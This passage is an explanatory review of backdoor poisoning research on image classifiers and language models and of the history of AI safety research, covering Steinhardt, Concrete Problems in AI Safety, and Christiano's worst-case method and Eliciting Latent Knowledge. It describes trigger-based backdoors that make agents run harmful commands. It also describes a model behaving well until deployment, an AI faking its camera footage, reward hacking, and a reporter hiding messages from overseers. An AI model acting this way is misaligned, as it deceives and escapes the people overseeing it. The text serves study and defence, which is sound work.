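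They also measured how much the robust estimate contributed. Out of 250 poisoned images, the method found 131 without rescaling, 203 when it rescaled with the ordinary covariance matrix and 249 with the robust one. Out of 125, the counts were 0, 51 and 124. SPECTRE reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.4 percent or less in every test of two families of attack, and removed every poisoned image in the main tests of a third.

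The theorem for the robust estimator doesn't cover these experiments because they use too few examples. It requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, which is nearly seven billion for representations with 4,096 dimensions and ε = 5 percent, but each class has 5,000. Hayase and colleagues first reduced the data to 100 dimensions or fewer, choosing the number separately for each attack because no fixed number worked for all of them. Even with 50 dimensions, the theorem would require about a million examples.

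Results elsewhere have been mixed. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures missed all the poisoned images in most tests, and in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), SPECTRE worked on some datasets but not others. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* studies models that many users train together without sharing their data. It gave the first theoretical justification for SPECTRE's approach, in a simplified setting. Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to models that process computer code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

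### A near-constant number of documents

Developers train language models on far more data than they can inspect, much of it from public websites that anyone can edit. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to write more documents to reach that percentage, and the attack would become less practical as models grew.

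In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models had about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The others, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, had half or twice that ratio. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and trained three models for each combination of settings.

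The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of 50 as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while text without the trigger remained coherent. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training text of a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent of that of a 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked almost equally well on the larger model, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

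Two further experiments by Souly and colleagues gave similar results. In the first, they continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed, and GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern.

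Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the pretraining experiments didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly points out that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model carry out a complex plan, such as stealing data.

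*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) addressed part of this gap. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a harmful command when it encountered the trigger.

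The backdoor survived all three stages. When the trigger was ordinary-looting text, the smallest model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 13 percent of prompts, the middle one for 52 percent and the largest for 93 percent. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model did so for about 10 percent. The largest model scored 58.5 percent on benchmarks with poison and 58.3 percent without, and agents almost never produced the command when the trigger was absent.

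The 0.1 percent rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents, and the attack was much weaker with fewer. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts. The number of documents an attacker needs may therefore depend heavily on the behaviour, and Hu and colleagues did not test how it changes with the amount of clean text. They studied only one fixed command and no model above 4 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the increase with model size continues beyond that.

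### Why a bound on average error misses a rare trigger

Robust statistics measures an attacker's power by ε, and its guarantees improve as ε falls. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, ε fell by a factor of more than 20 between the smallest and largest models, but the backdoor worked equally well. This result doesn't contradict the theorems, because they bound a different quantity.

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction p of ordinary inputs and the model fails on every input that contains it. This adds at most p to the average error, so a bound of B on the average error can't rule out the backdoor if p is below B. For the 13-billion-parameter model, ε was about 0.0000016 and √ε is about 0.0013. Leaving out constants, an error bound of order √ε would allow the model to fail completely on any type of input rarer than about one in 800, and the better rate of order ε would allow this for types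 rarer than one in 600,000. An attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs by chance, then use it as often as they like once the model is deployed.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the average harm that poisoned training text does to a language model's performance on clean text, and explicitly left backdoors aside. Their measurements fitted a non-integer power of ε. A simple argument suggests that the harm should instead be proportional to ε², because poison moves the parameters by an amount of order ε, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance.

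They traced such powers to data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. In an exactly solvable regression model, the average harm is of order ε^(q/(q+2)) when the dimension grows in proportion to the data, and of order ε^(2−2/q) when data are plentiful. Here q is larger when extreme values are rarer. If q is 4 and ε falls a hundredfold, the harm falls by a factor of about 22 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. In both cases the harm vanishes as ε approaches zero, whereas the gibberish backdoor needed only a certain number of documents.

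One reason may be that ε is the poisoned fraction of the whole dataset, while the attacker may have written every document that contains a rare trigger. Among those documents the genuine fraction α is zero, so filtering lacks the honest majority it needs and list-decoding lacks even an honest minority. A few checked documents wouldn't help either, unless some of them contained the trigger. Adding clean text reduces ε but supplies few examples of the right response to the trigger. Another possible reason, which Souly and colleagues point to, is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

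Detection also becomes harder as ε falls. At the poison rate of the 13-billion-parameter model, Tran and colleagues' condition would require the clean and poisoned means to be about 1,900σ apart, compared with 11σ when ε is 5 percent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and SPECTRE detected groups that the original method missed. But one of the smallest groups that SPECTRE removed completely was 62 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, a poison rate more than 7,000 times that of the 250 documents.

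The same difficulty appears after pretraining. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the examples that train a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked on over 90 percent of prompts with the trigger. The attack's success rate on prompts without the trigger stayed near zero, so a test of average behaviour would not have detected the backdoor.

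A useful guarantee against backdoors would have to cover individual inputs that an attacker may choose later, a problem that the formal theory of backdoor detection addresses. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to restrict what an agent can do and check its commands before they run than to filter its training data, since a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document.

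## Safety problems written for machine learning researchers

While they worked on corrupted data, some of the same researchers were trying to interest their field in the dangers of advanced AI. Jacob Steinhardt did both openly. Near the end of his doctorate, Steinhardt listed three research directions on his Stanford homepage:

- provably secure machine learning, which should withstand every attack within a threat model
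- "contracts" for models, meaning guarantees that hold across many different distributions of inputs
- algorithms that report low confidence when they have had too little computing time to find a good answer

Below the list, he added that he was interested in the long-term impacts of AI and linked to an essay on the subject. He consulted part-time for Open Philanthropy and planned to spend time there and at OpenAI before joining the statistics faculty at Berkeley in 2019.

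### A dispute over statistical guarantees

Steinhardt was debating AI risk well before the 2016 papers. In October 2013, he and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, questioned the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the mathematical problems of making superhuman AI safe. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript.

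Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, thought that developers would have to design a powerful AI to be safe from the start. Steinhardt wasn't convinced, and thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later in a system's development they could apply it. He also questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt then disagreed about statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said that if a system passed a thousand independent trials, he would trust it on the next one if that trial came from the same distribution. But releasing a system into the real world after 10,000 tests in simulation is not another draw from the same distribution. A superintelligent system would also face conditions that nobody could have varied in earlier tests. Steinhardt agreed that making such a system safe would take far more work than making a Mars rover safe, but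 he didn't want to rely entirely on formal proofs.

The later theorems on corrupted data wouldn't have settled this argument, because Yudkowsky's concern was that the distribution of interest would itself change.

### Who paid for the research

Funders concerned about AI risk supported Steinhardt's research group early on. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk funded the grants together with Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000. Percy Liang, Steinhardt's doctoral adviser, received a grant of $255,160.

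In the proposal that Kumar (2016) reproduces in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, Liang planned to train models for a family of conditions rather than a single set. He would use minimax optimisation, which looks for the model whose worst performance over that family is as good as possible. He also proposed to study how a system can learn hidden quantities, such as the human values behind a driver's actions, and how it can detect that its assumptions have failed. One resulting paper described a program that, under certain modelling assumptions, is guaranteed either to answer a question correctly or to decline to answer. Liang said that average accuracy "is not a good interface for AI safety", and asked what anyone should do with a system that is 80 percent reliable.

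In May 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists three aims for this and similar grants: to train younger researchers, make technical progress and establish AI safety as a research field. The foundation later added $1,500,000. After Steinhardt moved to Berkeley, it recommended $1,111,000 over three years for his students to work on robustness, value learning (inferring what people want) and ways of combining different people's preferences.

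The papers on resilience and certified defences also acknowledge funding from these sources. The funding shows that people worried about advanced AI considered the work worth paying for, but it is weak evidence of why the researchers did it. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most and deliberately left him free to choose his topics. Liang expected to spend only about a fifth of his research time on the agenda. In their papers, Steinhardt and colleagues and Charikar and colleagues gave reasons unrelated to advanced AI. Steinhardt's essays are better evidence of his motives.

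### The essay of June 2015

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), Steinhardt asked other AI researchers whether AI deserves as much care as a bridge and whether it also needs precautions that bridges don't.

He answered yes to the first question, even for the systems of the time. Machine learning models were hard to understand and hard to divide into separate parts, and nobody could say in advance when a model trained in one situation would work in another. He cited a program for recognising names in text that was 92 percent accurate on one dataset and 58 percent accurate on another that looked similar. He expected his colleagues to agree about these faults, but noted that few were working on the problem.

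He answered the second question with a tentative yes. He counted only dangers that could affect a large fraction of the world's population, including cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment, systems too complex for people to understand or overrule, and a powerful AI that pursues too narrow a goal. He thought each was unlikely but not implausible, and that the total risk might be large.

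The narrow-goal scenario depends on the argument that wrong values are harder to correct than false beliefs. An AI that learns a false fact will make wrong predictions, so it can notice and correct the mistake, but an AI that learns the wrong values may never receive such a signal. Steinhardt considered this difference fundamental rather than a fault of current methods, and concluded that it is easier to improve an AI's abilities than its values. He disagreed with the strongest form of Nick Bostrom's thesis that beliefs and values are independent, but thought that the difficulty of learning values often led to similar conclusions.

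He recommended five areas of research:

1. Algorithms that learn values, so that programmers don't have to write them by hand.
2. A better theory of learning from weak evidence. People are often wrong about what they value, and they often act immorally, so neither their statements nor their actions are a reliable guide.
3. Formal specification and proof. This was difficult even for simple tasks, since nobody knew how to state mathematically that a program transcribes speech correctly.
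4. Ways to make an AI's reasoning transparent.
5. Studies of particular risks, such as the use of machine learning in cyber-attacks.

The second area is closest to his work on corrupted data. He wanted guarantees, under well-understood assumptions, that an algorithm can recover something from only indirect observations.

Steinhardt also addressed the objection that it was too early to discuss such risks. He found the objection reasonable in the abstract, but argued that researchers already understood some of the risks, that some would arise in the medium term, and that much of the research would make existing systems more useful. Paul Christiano and Liang commented on a draft, as did Holden Karnofsky, who had organised the 2013 discussion.

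### Good predictions from a wrong model

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explained more precisely how an AI could learn the wrong values. A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data, and mis-specified otherwise. Training a well-specified model to predict accurately also recovers the true parameters, given enough data and some technical conditions. A mis-specified model can predict accurately even when its parameters are misleading.

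His simplest example is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose the true relationship is y = x². If the data cover only values of x between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than 0.17. If they cover values between 2 and 3, the best line is just as accurate but has a slope of 5, because the curve has no single true slope. At x = 10, the line fitted between 0 and 1 predicts about 10, but the correct value is 100. Collecting more data from the same range wouldn't reduce this error.

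The problem also affects quantities that have a true value nobody observes. Economists infer what consumers want from what they buy. Suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the economists' model has no information about the weather. The model may attribute the preference to something else that varied with the temperature. Or it may treat the unexplained variation as indifference and underestimate how much people care about the choice. Either way, it may still predict purchases well in conditions like those in the data. An AI that infers human values from human behaviour faces the same difficulty, because any model of how people make decisions and mistakes is likely to leave something out.

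Steinhardt suggested judging a model by its predictions in many hypothetical situations instead of only the situations in its training data. The model would then have to correctly represent any aspect of a person's values that would affect their actions in one of these situations. He acknowledged that it was unclear how to train a model this way, since nobody observes what would have happened in situations that didn't occur.

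One reader replied that an AI capable of learning values would notice that a line fits a parabola badly and try other curves until one fit. This works for the parabola if the data cover enough of it, but it works less well for values, because different accounts of what a person wants and how they err can predict exactly the same behaviour. Another reader doubted that reasoning about hypothetical situations could get around mis-specification at all.

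Robust statistics doesn't solve this problem. If a model of human behaviour is slightly wrong about everybody, removing outliers doesn't help, because there are no correctly modelled inliers to recover.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) presented AI safety to machine learning researchers as a list of technical problems. Its six authors, including Steinhardt and Christiano, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

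| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster | Wrong objective |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess, or disable its own vision, instead of cleaning | Wrong objective |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because it can't ask about every object | Right objective, but too expensive to check often |
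| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Learning process |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor | Learning process |

Safe exploration and distributional shift are the closest to worst-case problems. A single disastrous experiment matters however well a robot does on average, and a robot that moves to a new building needs to work in conditions its training didn't cover. Liang's minimax proposal and Steinhardt's "contracts" both address distributional shift.

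In reward hacking, the learning algorithm is something like an adversary, although nobody intends harm. It searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, so it may find a flaw in the reward function that random testing would miss. Scalable oversight is closer to the crowdsourcing problem, in which a manager can check only a few items.

For side effects, the main difficulty is to define what the robot should avoid. Amodei and colleagues considered several definitions and pointed out problems with each:

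- A robot could lose reward whenever its surroundings differ from their initial state. But it would then try to prevent all change, including changes that other people make.
- Its designers could instead compare the results of its actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But "doing nothing" can itself be harmful, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box and suddenly stops.
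- They could penalise the robot for having too much influence, using a measure called empowerment. This measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, in bits of information. A button that cuts off the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

Amodei and colleagues presented these ideas as starting points and suggested that a robot might learn a general penalty for side effects from many tasks. A robot that paints walls and one that cleans floors should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty learned on one task might carry over to another.

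The paper mentions superintelligence only briefly, to explain why it leaves the subject aside. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully, and that doing so can lead to imprecise speculation. They based their case on three trends in existing research: the growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for its actions; more complex agents and environments; and greater autonomy. They were still concerned about the long term, since they expected the five problems to become more important as AI grew more capable, but they wanted to study it through problems that researchers could already test.

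The problems were deliberately written for machine learning researchers. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Olah described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and called for grounding the concerns in real machine learning research.

Many researchers at the time wanted to avoid the long-term question. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled watching all four of that year's White House symposia on AI and noticing how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. In October, Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in AI had reacted badly to the focus on superintelligence. He quoted the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, who had called it a distraction from the real problems of existing AI, such as racial and gender bias.

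The list itself seems to have had a warmer reception, although the early evidence is thin. Two months after the paper's release, the Future of Life Institute called it "well-received" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), but the institute was promoting research on AI safety. Liang was also encouraged by a workshop on reliable machine learning at a major conference that June, where participants discussed attacks on training data and ways to verify what a system has learned. He thought a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions. The workshop took place within days of the paper's release, so it shows that such problems already had an audience.

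### Unsolved Problems in ML Safety

Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, offered a new list. Steinhardt and John Schulman of OpenAI had also been authors of the 2016 paper. The other two authors were Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google. They divided the field into four problems:

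- robustness, or withstanding hazards
- monitoring, or identifying hazards
- alignment, or steering a system's behaviour
- external safety, or reducing hazards in the way people deploy a system

Worst cases are more prominent here than in 2016. Robustness includes withstanding both rare, extreme events and deliberate attacks, and monitoring includes searching for backdoors. Hendrycks and colleagues defined safety research as having a special concern for "long-term and long-tail risks", with long-tail risks being individually rare events that may be very harmful.

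They justified the list by the rapid growth of machine learning systems, their new capabilities and their use in high-stakes settings. A reader can accept these reasons without holding any particular view about superintelligence. Hendrycks said that he planned to win researchers over with interesting problems rather than philosophical arguments. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a global catastrophe may still enjoy working on robustness. But researchers who join because a problem is interesting may choose the version that is easiest to publish on, even if it has little bearing on the danger that led the authors to list it.

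### Engineering and philosophy

In January 2022, Steinhardt began a blog series called *More Is Different for AI*, in which he argued that technical problems based on current systems weren't enough. He distinguished two approaches to the risks of future AI. The engineering approach starts with existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. The philosophy approach starts with very advanced systems and relies on thought experiments, such as Bostrom's AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else.

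The two approaches sometimes lead to the same problem, such as unfamiliar inputs, for different reasons. An engineer may think of a self-driving car on an unusual road. A philosopher may expect more data to solve that problem and worry instead about tasks for which people can't provide correct examples even in principle.

Steinhardt wrote that he had started out mostly on the engineering side, but with more sympathy for philosophy than the median machine learning researcher. He put the median researcher's sympathy at about 0 percent, based on his own impression. He added that committed engineers tended to see the philosophy approach as confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers saw most engineering work as irrelevant to long-term safety.

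Steinhardt argued for taking philosophy seriously by using the kind of evidence engineers rely on. The title of the series comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large systems can behave in ways that their parts don't. A small amount of uranium does nothing remarkable, for instance, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear chain reaction. Steinhardt pointed out that machine learning had also changed in kind as it grew. Large language models had become able to learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without being specifically trained to do so. Given this record, researchers should expect more such changes, and studying only current systems will not reveal them in advance.

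Thought experiments are one way to anticipate safety problems. Steinhardt discussed one in which a model acquires a goal its developers did not intend. The model understands that it is in training and that its developers would change it if it behaved badly, so it behaves well until they deploy it, and then pursues its own goal. Steinhardt thought that some failures of this sort might appear too quickly for researchers to wait to see one first.

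He also thought that the philosophy approach undervalued experiments, because findings about current systems often apply surprisingly well to later, more capable ones. He thought neither approach was enough alone, and recommended using thought experiments to identify possible failures and experiments to study them.

Steinhardt's position had changed since 2013, when Yudkowsky argued that tests of weaker systems can't guarantee the safety of a much more capable one. By 2022, he accepted that larger systems might fail in entirely new ways, but he still expected experiments on smaller ones to help researchers prepare.

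## Christiano's worst-case method for alignment research

Paul Christiano preferred to start with thought experiments alone, whereas Steinhardt wanted thought experiments and real experiments to inform each other. Christiano had moved from theory to applied alignment research in 2016. In 2021 he returned to theory and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. He explained how he worked in *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021).

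Christiano wanted to avoid what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most proposals for avoiding it depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as what neural networks learn, how they behave in new situations and how this changes as they grow. He wanted a training algorithm that would work however these facts turned out. It also had to be competitive, so that developers who used it wouldn't fall far behind those who ignored safety.

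### Proposing algorithms and breaking them

The method is a loop:

1. Take an ordinary training method as a benchmark. It produces a capable AI, but one that may be misaligned.
2. Propose an algorithm that might match the benchmark's abilities without its dangers.
3. Look for a story in which this algorithm produces an AI that is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.
4. Fill in the details. If they contradict each other or known facts, drop the story.
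5. If the story survives, revise or replace the algorithm. If no better algorithm comes to mind, consider adding an assumption about the world that rules the story out.
6. Repeat.

The story has to be plausible but needn't be likely. The loop can end with a precise algorithm that nobody can break, which engineers should then build and test. It can also end with a general account of why every algorithm fails, and Christiano counted that as a success too.

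*My research methodology* contains three rounds of the loop. In the first, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters and finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and shows people pleasant but false footage, which they rate above any real outcome. Christiano added details to test whether the story made sense. For instance, the AI might change some configuration files in a way that creates a security hole, then send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

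The second algorithm, iterated amplification, trains AI assistants to point out consequences that the raters would miss. But the AI may have learned its model of the world from a huge number of videos, through a process too complex to divide into pieces that assistants could check. It might then be able to infer what code is running on a computer outside every camera's view, while the assistants have no way to find out.

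Imitative generalisation, the third algorithm, searches for a description of the world that people can understand and use to make the same predictions. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts the videos by simulating individual atoms. Adding facts about people or diamonds would lengthen the description without improving the predictions, so the search would leave them out. He then noticed that the story was inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer. The same problem arose in a revised story, in which the AI uses concepts simpler than atoms but still alien to people.

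One commenter compared Christiano's loop to a technique for writing programs automatically. The goal is an algorithm that is safe in every plausible world, but it is hard to search over algorithms and worlds at the same time, so the technique alternates between two easier searches. One looks for a world in which the current algorithm fails and adds it to a list, and the other looks for an algorithm that is safe in every world on the list. Christiano's loop stops when people can't think of another counterexample, whereas in programming a computer can sometimes establish that none exists.

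### Why the worst case might be easier

A guarantee for every plausible case is harder to achieve than good behaviour in the typical case. Christiano gave three reasons why it might still be easier to work on:

- Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice.
- Researchers can study simple or extreme toy cases, because the algorithm has to work in those too.
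- The resulting algorithm has a good chance of working even if nobody can predict what future AI will look like or how soon it will arrive.

A commenter replied that only the third reason makes the task simpler. One failure story is enough to reject an algorithm, but accepting an algorithm means ruling out every such story, which seems to require understanding how the algorithm behaves. The commenter also worried that solutions to toy cases wouldn't work on real systems. Christiano answered that existing proposals were far from passing even the toy cases, so researchers could make quick progress for some time. Once they couldn't find a failure story for an algorithm, they would try to explain why none was possible. His answer supports using the method to discard bad ideas early, but it leaves open how researchers would know that a surviving idea is good.

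Others objected that the stories involve unrealistic AI systems, since no neural network would learn to simulate atoms. Christiano expected powerful networks to reason in ways that at least resemble the simple cases, for example by drawing logical conclusions or modelling physics at some level of detail. He doubted that a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning. A larger, messier network is more likely to contain some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to consist entirely of such parts.

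Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent, which many people thought far too high. One reason he gave was that researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't. However, those problems are usually stated exactly, and he admitted that his was not. He also remarked that academics tend to pick problems they expect to be tractable, which would make their record look better than it is.

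Christiano did not expect theory to produce a proof of safety or to be enough on its own. He expected the later applied work to cost orders of magnitude more than the theory, and he thought there was perhaps an even chance that no major theoretical insight would come. He therefore wanted experimental work to continue in parallel.

### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a long report that applied the method to a single problem. They presented the research as a game between a builder, who proposes ways to train an AI, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples.

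An AI protects a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Its predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, making the video look the same as if the diamond were safe. To predict the video correctly, the predictor may have had to model the thief's actions. If so, information about the theft is represented somewhere inside the predictor, although people can't see the theft in the video.

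Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The obvious way is to train it on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would get every one of these cases right:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
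- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most. More examples of the same kind don't help, just as more data from the same range didn't help Steinhardt fit a straight line to a curve. Checked examples were enough in the crowdsourcing problem because the manager could judge items on which the genuine group and the impostors disagreed, but here people can't judge the cases on which the reporters disagree.

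One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters during training. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people interpret videos, whereas the direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. If that mapping is simpler than the model of human interpretation, the penalty favours the honest direct translator.

The breaker replies that the dictionary could be longer than the model of a person. Suppose that model takes a million bits to write down. If the predictor represents the world in terms of objects such as diamonds and thieves, the dictionary might take 100,000 bits, and the penalty works. If it uses completely unfamiliar concepts, the dictionary might take ten million bits, and the penalty selects the human simulator. A more capable predictor might need an even longer dictionary, while the model of a person would stay the same length. Nobody knows which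 case is more realistic, but the second is plausible, so the proposal fails under this method.

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to submit other proposals, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. Many entrants had independently arrived at similar ideas, most of which ARC had already considered, and ARC published counterexamples to the main groups of proposals. Proposals in one of these groups rewarded the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task. A reporter could get this reward by hiding useful information in its choice of words, which the second AI would learn to decode but people would not notice.

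The contest showed that the method can reject proposals quickly. The contest is weaker evidence that the problem has no solution, because entrants had only a few weeks and ARC itself decided which counterexamples were plausible.

### Comparison with a robust-statistics theorem

Christiano's 2016 theorem on reputation systems holds no matter what malicious users do, and his alignment method aims for a similar kind of assurance. The table compares the method with the theorem for the 2016 filter.

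| | The filter's theorem | Christiano's method |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Someone who sees all the data and replaces some of it | Nobody in particular; researchers imagine the worst model that training could produce and the worst circumstances for it |
| Limit on the adversary | May replace at most a fraction ε of the points | The story may not contradict known facts or stated assumptions |
| Assumption about the good part | The genuine points come from a Gaussian distribution | No fixed assumption; researchers add some when they need them |
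| Success | The error stays below a stated bound | Nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment, and the algorithm is competitive |
| Who can check it | Anyone who can follow the proof | People with enough experience to judge whether a story is plausible |

The filter's theorem depends on the limit on the adversary, which ensures that most of the data is genuine. Alignment has no obvious counterpart to ε. If a training process produces a deceptive model, researchers can't assume that most of the model is honest and use that part to correct the rest.

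Assumptions play a similar role in Christiano's method, but researchers choose them as they work. One example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can gain influence by any strategy available to a misaligned AI. Another is that the AI is capable enough to understand language and has a rough idea of what people want, which rules out stories about very weak models.

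A commenter thought that alignment researchers were much too reluctant to add assumptions. The commenter had designed an AI with safety interlocks, could always construct a very unlikely story in which the interlocks failed, and asked whether Christiano would accept the assumption that such a failure has a very low probability. A theorem about random data can allow for rare failures because the distribution of the genuine points determines how rare they are, but nobody has such a distribution for a story about a future AI.

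Christiano acknowledged a "real, big divergence" from traditional theory, because no one can write down every detail of a story about the world. He expected this to make theorists much harder to persuade. A theorist who tests an algorithm on a graph made of two dense clusters joined by two edges can list every point and edge for anyone who doubts the example. Christiano considered this mostly a difference of degree, since theorists rarely write out the full graph either, and researchers can describe some toy cases exactly, down to the order in which an imaginary AI searches for proofs.

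The difference matters most when the search for counterexamples finds nothing. A proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of, but years of failed attempts to break an algorithm do not. For example, Koh and colleagues broke data-cleaning defences with new attacks.

### The analogy with cryptography

Christiano's main precedent was the early history of modern cryptography. Researchers began by telling stories about how someone might learn part of a secret, and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. One such definition, semantic security, requires that an encrypted message reveal nothing useful about its contents to anyone with limited computing power. Christiano thought alignment might be at the same early stage. He thought theorists were reluctant to work on such problems partly because their field increasingly preferred to avoid questions that are hard to formalise.

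Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, asked why the analogy didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic. Practical systems with security proofs have turned out to be flawed because a definition left something out or an assumption was false. If experts make such mistakes in cryptography, they may well make them about AI.

Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system before anyone carries them out. In his experience, such systems fail because their builders don't give security enough priority. He guessed that for almost any system with a security proof, an outsider with his background could quickly describe attacks that the proof doesn't cover. As a test, he suggested comparing the security proof for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, with the software people use. He expected that experts already knew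 of an important gap between them.

He also doubted that the analogy was close, because cryptography has to withstand adversaries who already exist, while alignment is more about not creating one. But he admitted that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where experts' analyses had been subtly wrong. His reply supports searching for failure stories, since that is how theorists find the gaps, but it is less reassuring for anyone who relies on a finished proof.

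Dai also asked what else Christiano would want before developers let such an AI become superintelligent. Christiano listed proofs of whatever properties researchers could prove, tests with hostile inputs, and experiments that make the training conditions as bad as the safety argument's assumptions allow.

### What counts as plausible

The answer to almost every question about the method depends on the word "plausible". One commenter arranged possible standards from the weakest to the strictest:

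1. Developers can explain how their method would work.
2. They have looked hard for failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. They have looked hard and can't find a plausible failure.
4. They can't find a failure that is even logically and physically possible.
5. They can also write down an argument for safety, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

Christiano's standard is the third. It becomes the fourth if almost any story counts as plausible, and the second if only fairly likely stories count. Christiano saw no need for a firm line between the third and the fourth. As research progresses, the most plausible remaining failure should become less and less plausible, until it is obviously far-fetched.

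Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the general approach, pointed out that one story seems to fit every algorithm. In the story, the AI learns a rule that works in every circumstance its designers considered but fails in one they overlooked, and disaster follows. Christiano said that he often starts from a story like this but then asks what the rule is, why training would produce it and why it would lead the AI to kill people. Sometimes the answers contradict each other, or he finds that training would favour a different rule. Since nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time, he eventually stops adding details and accepts that the story is plausible.

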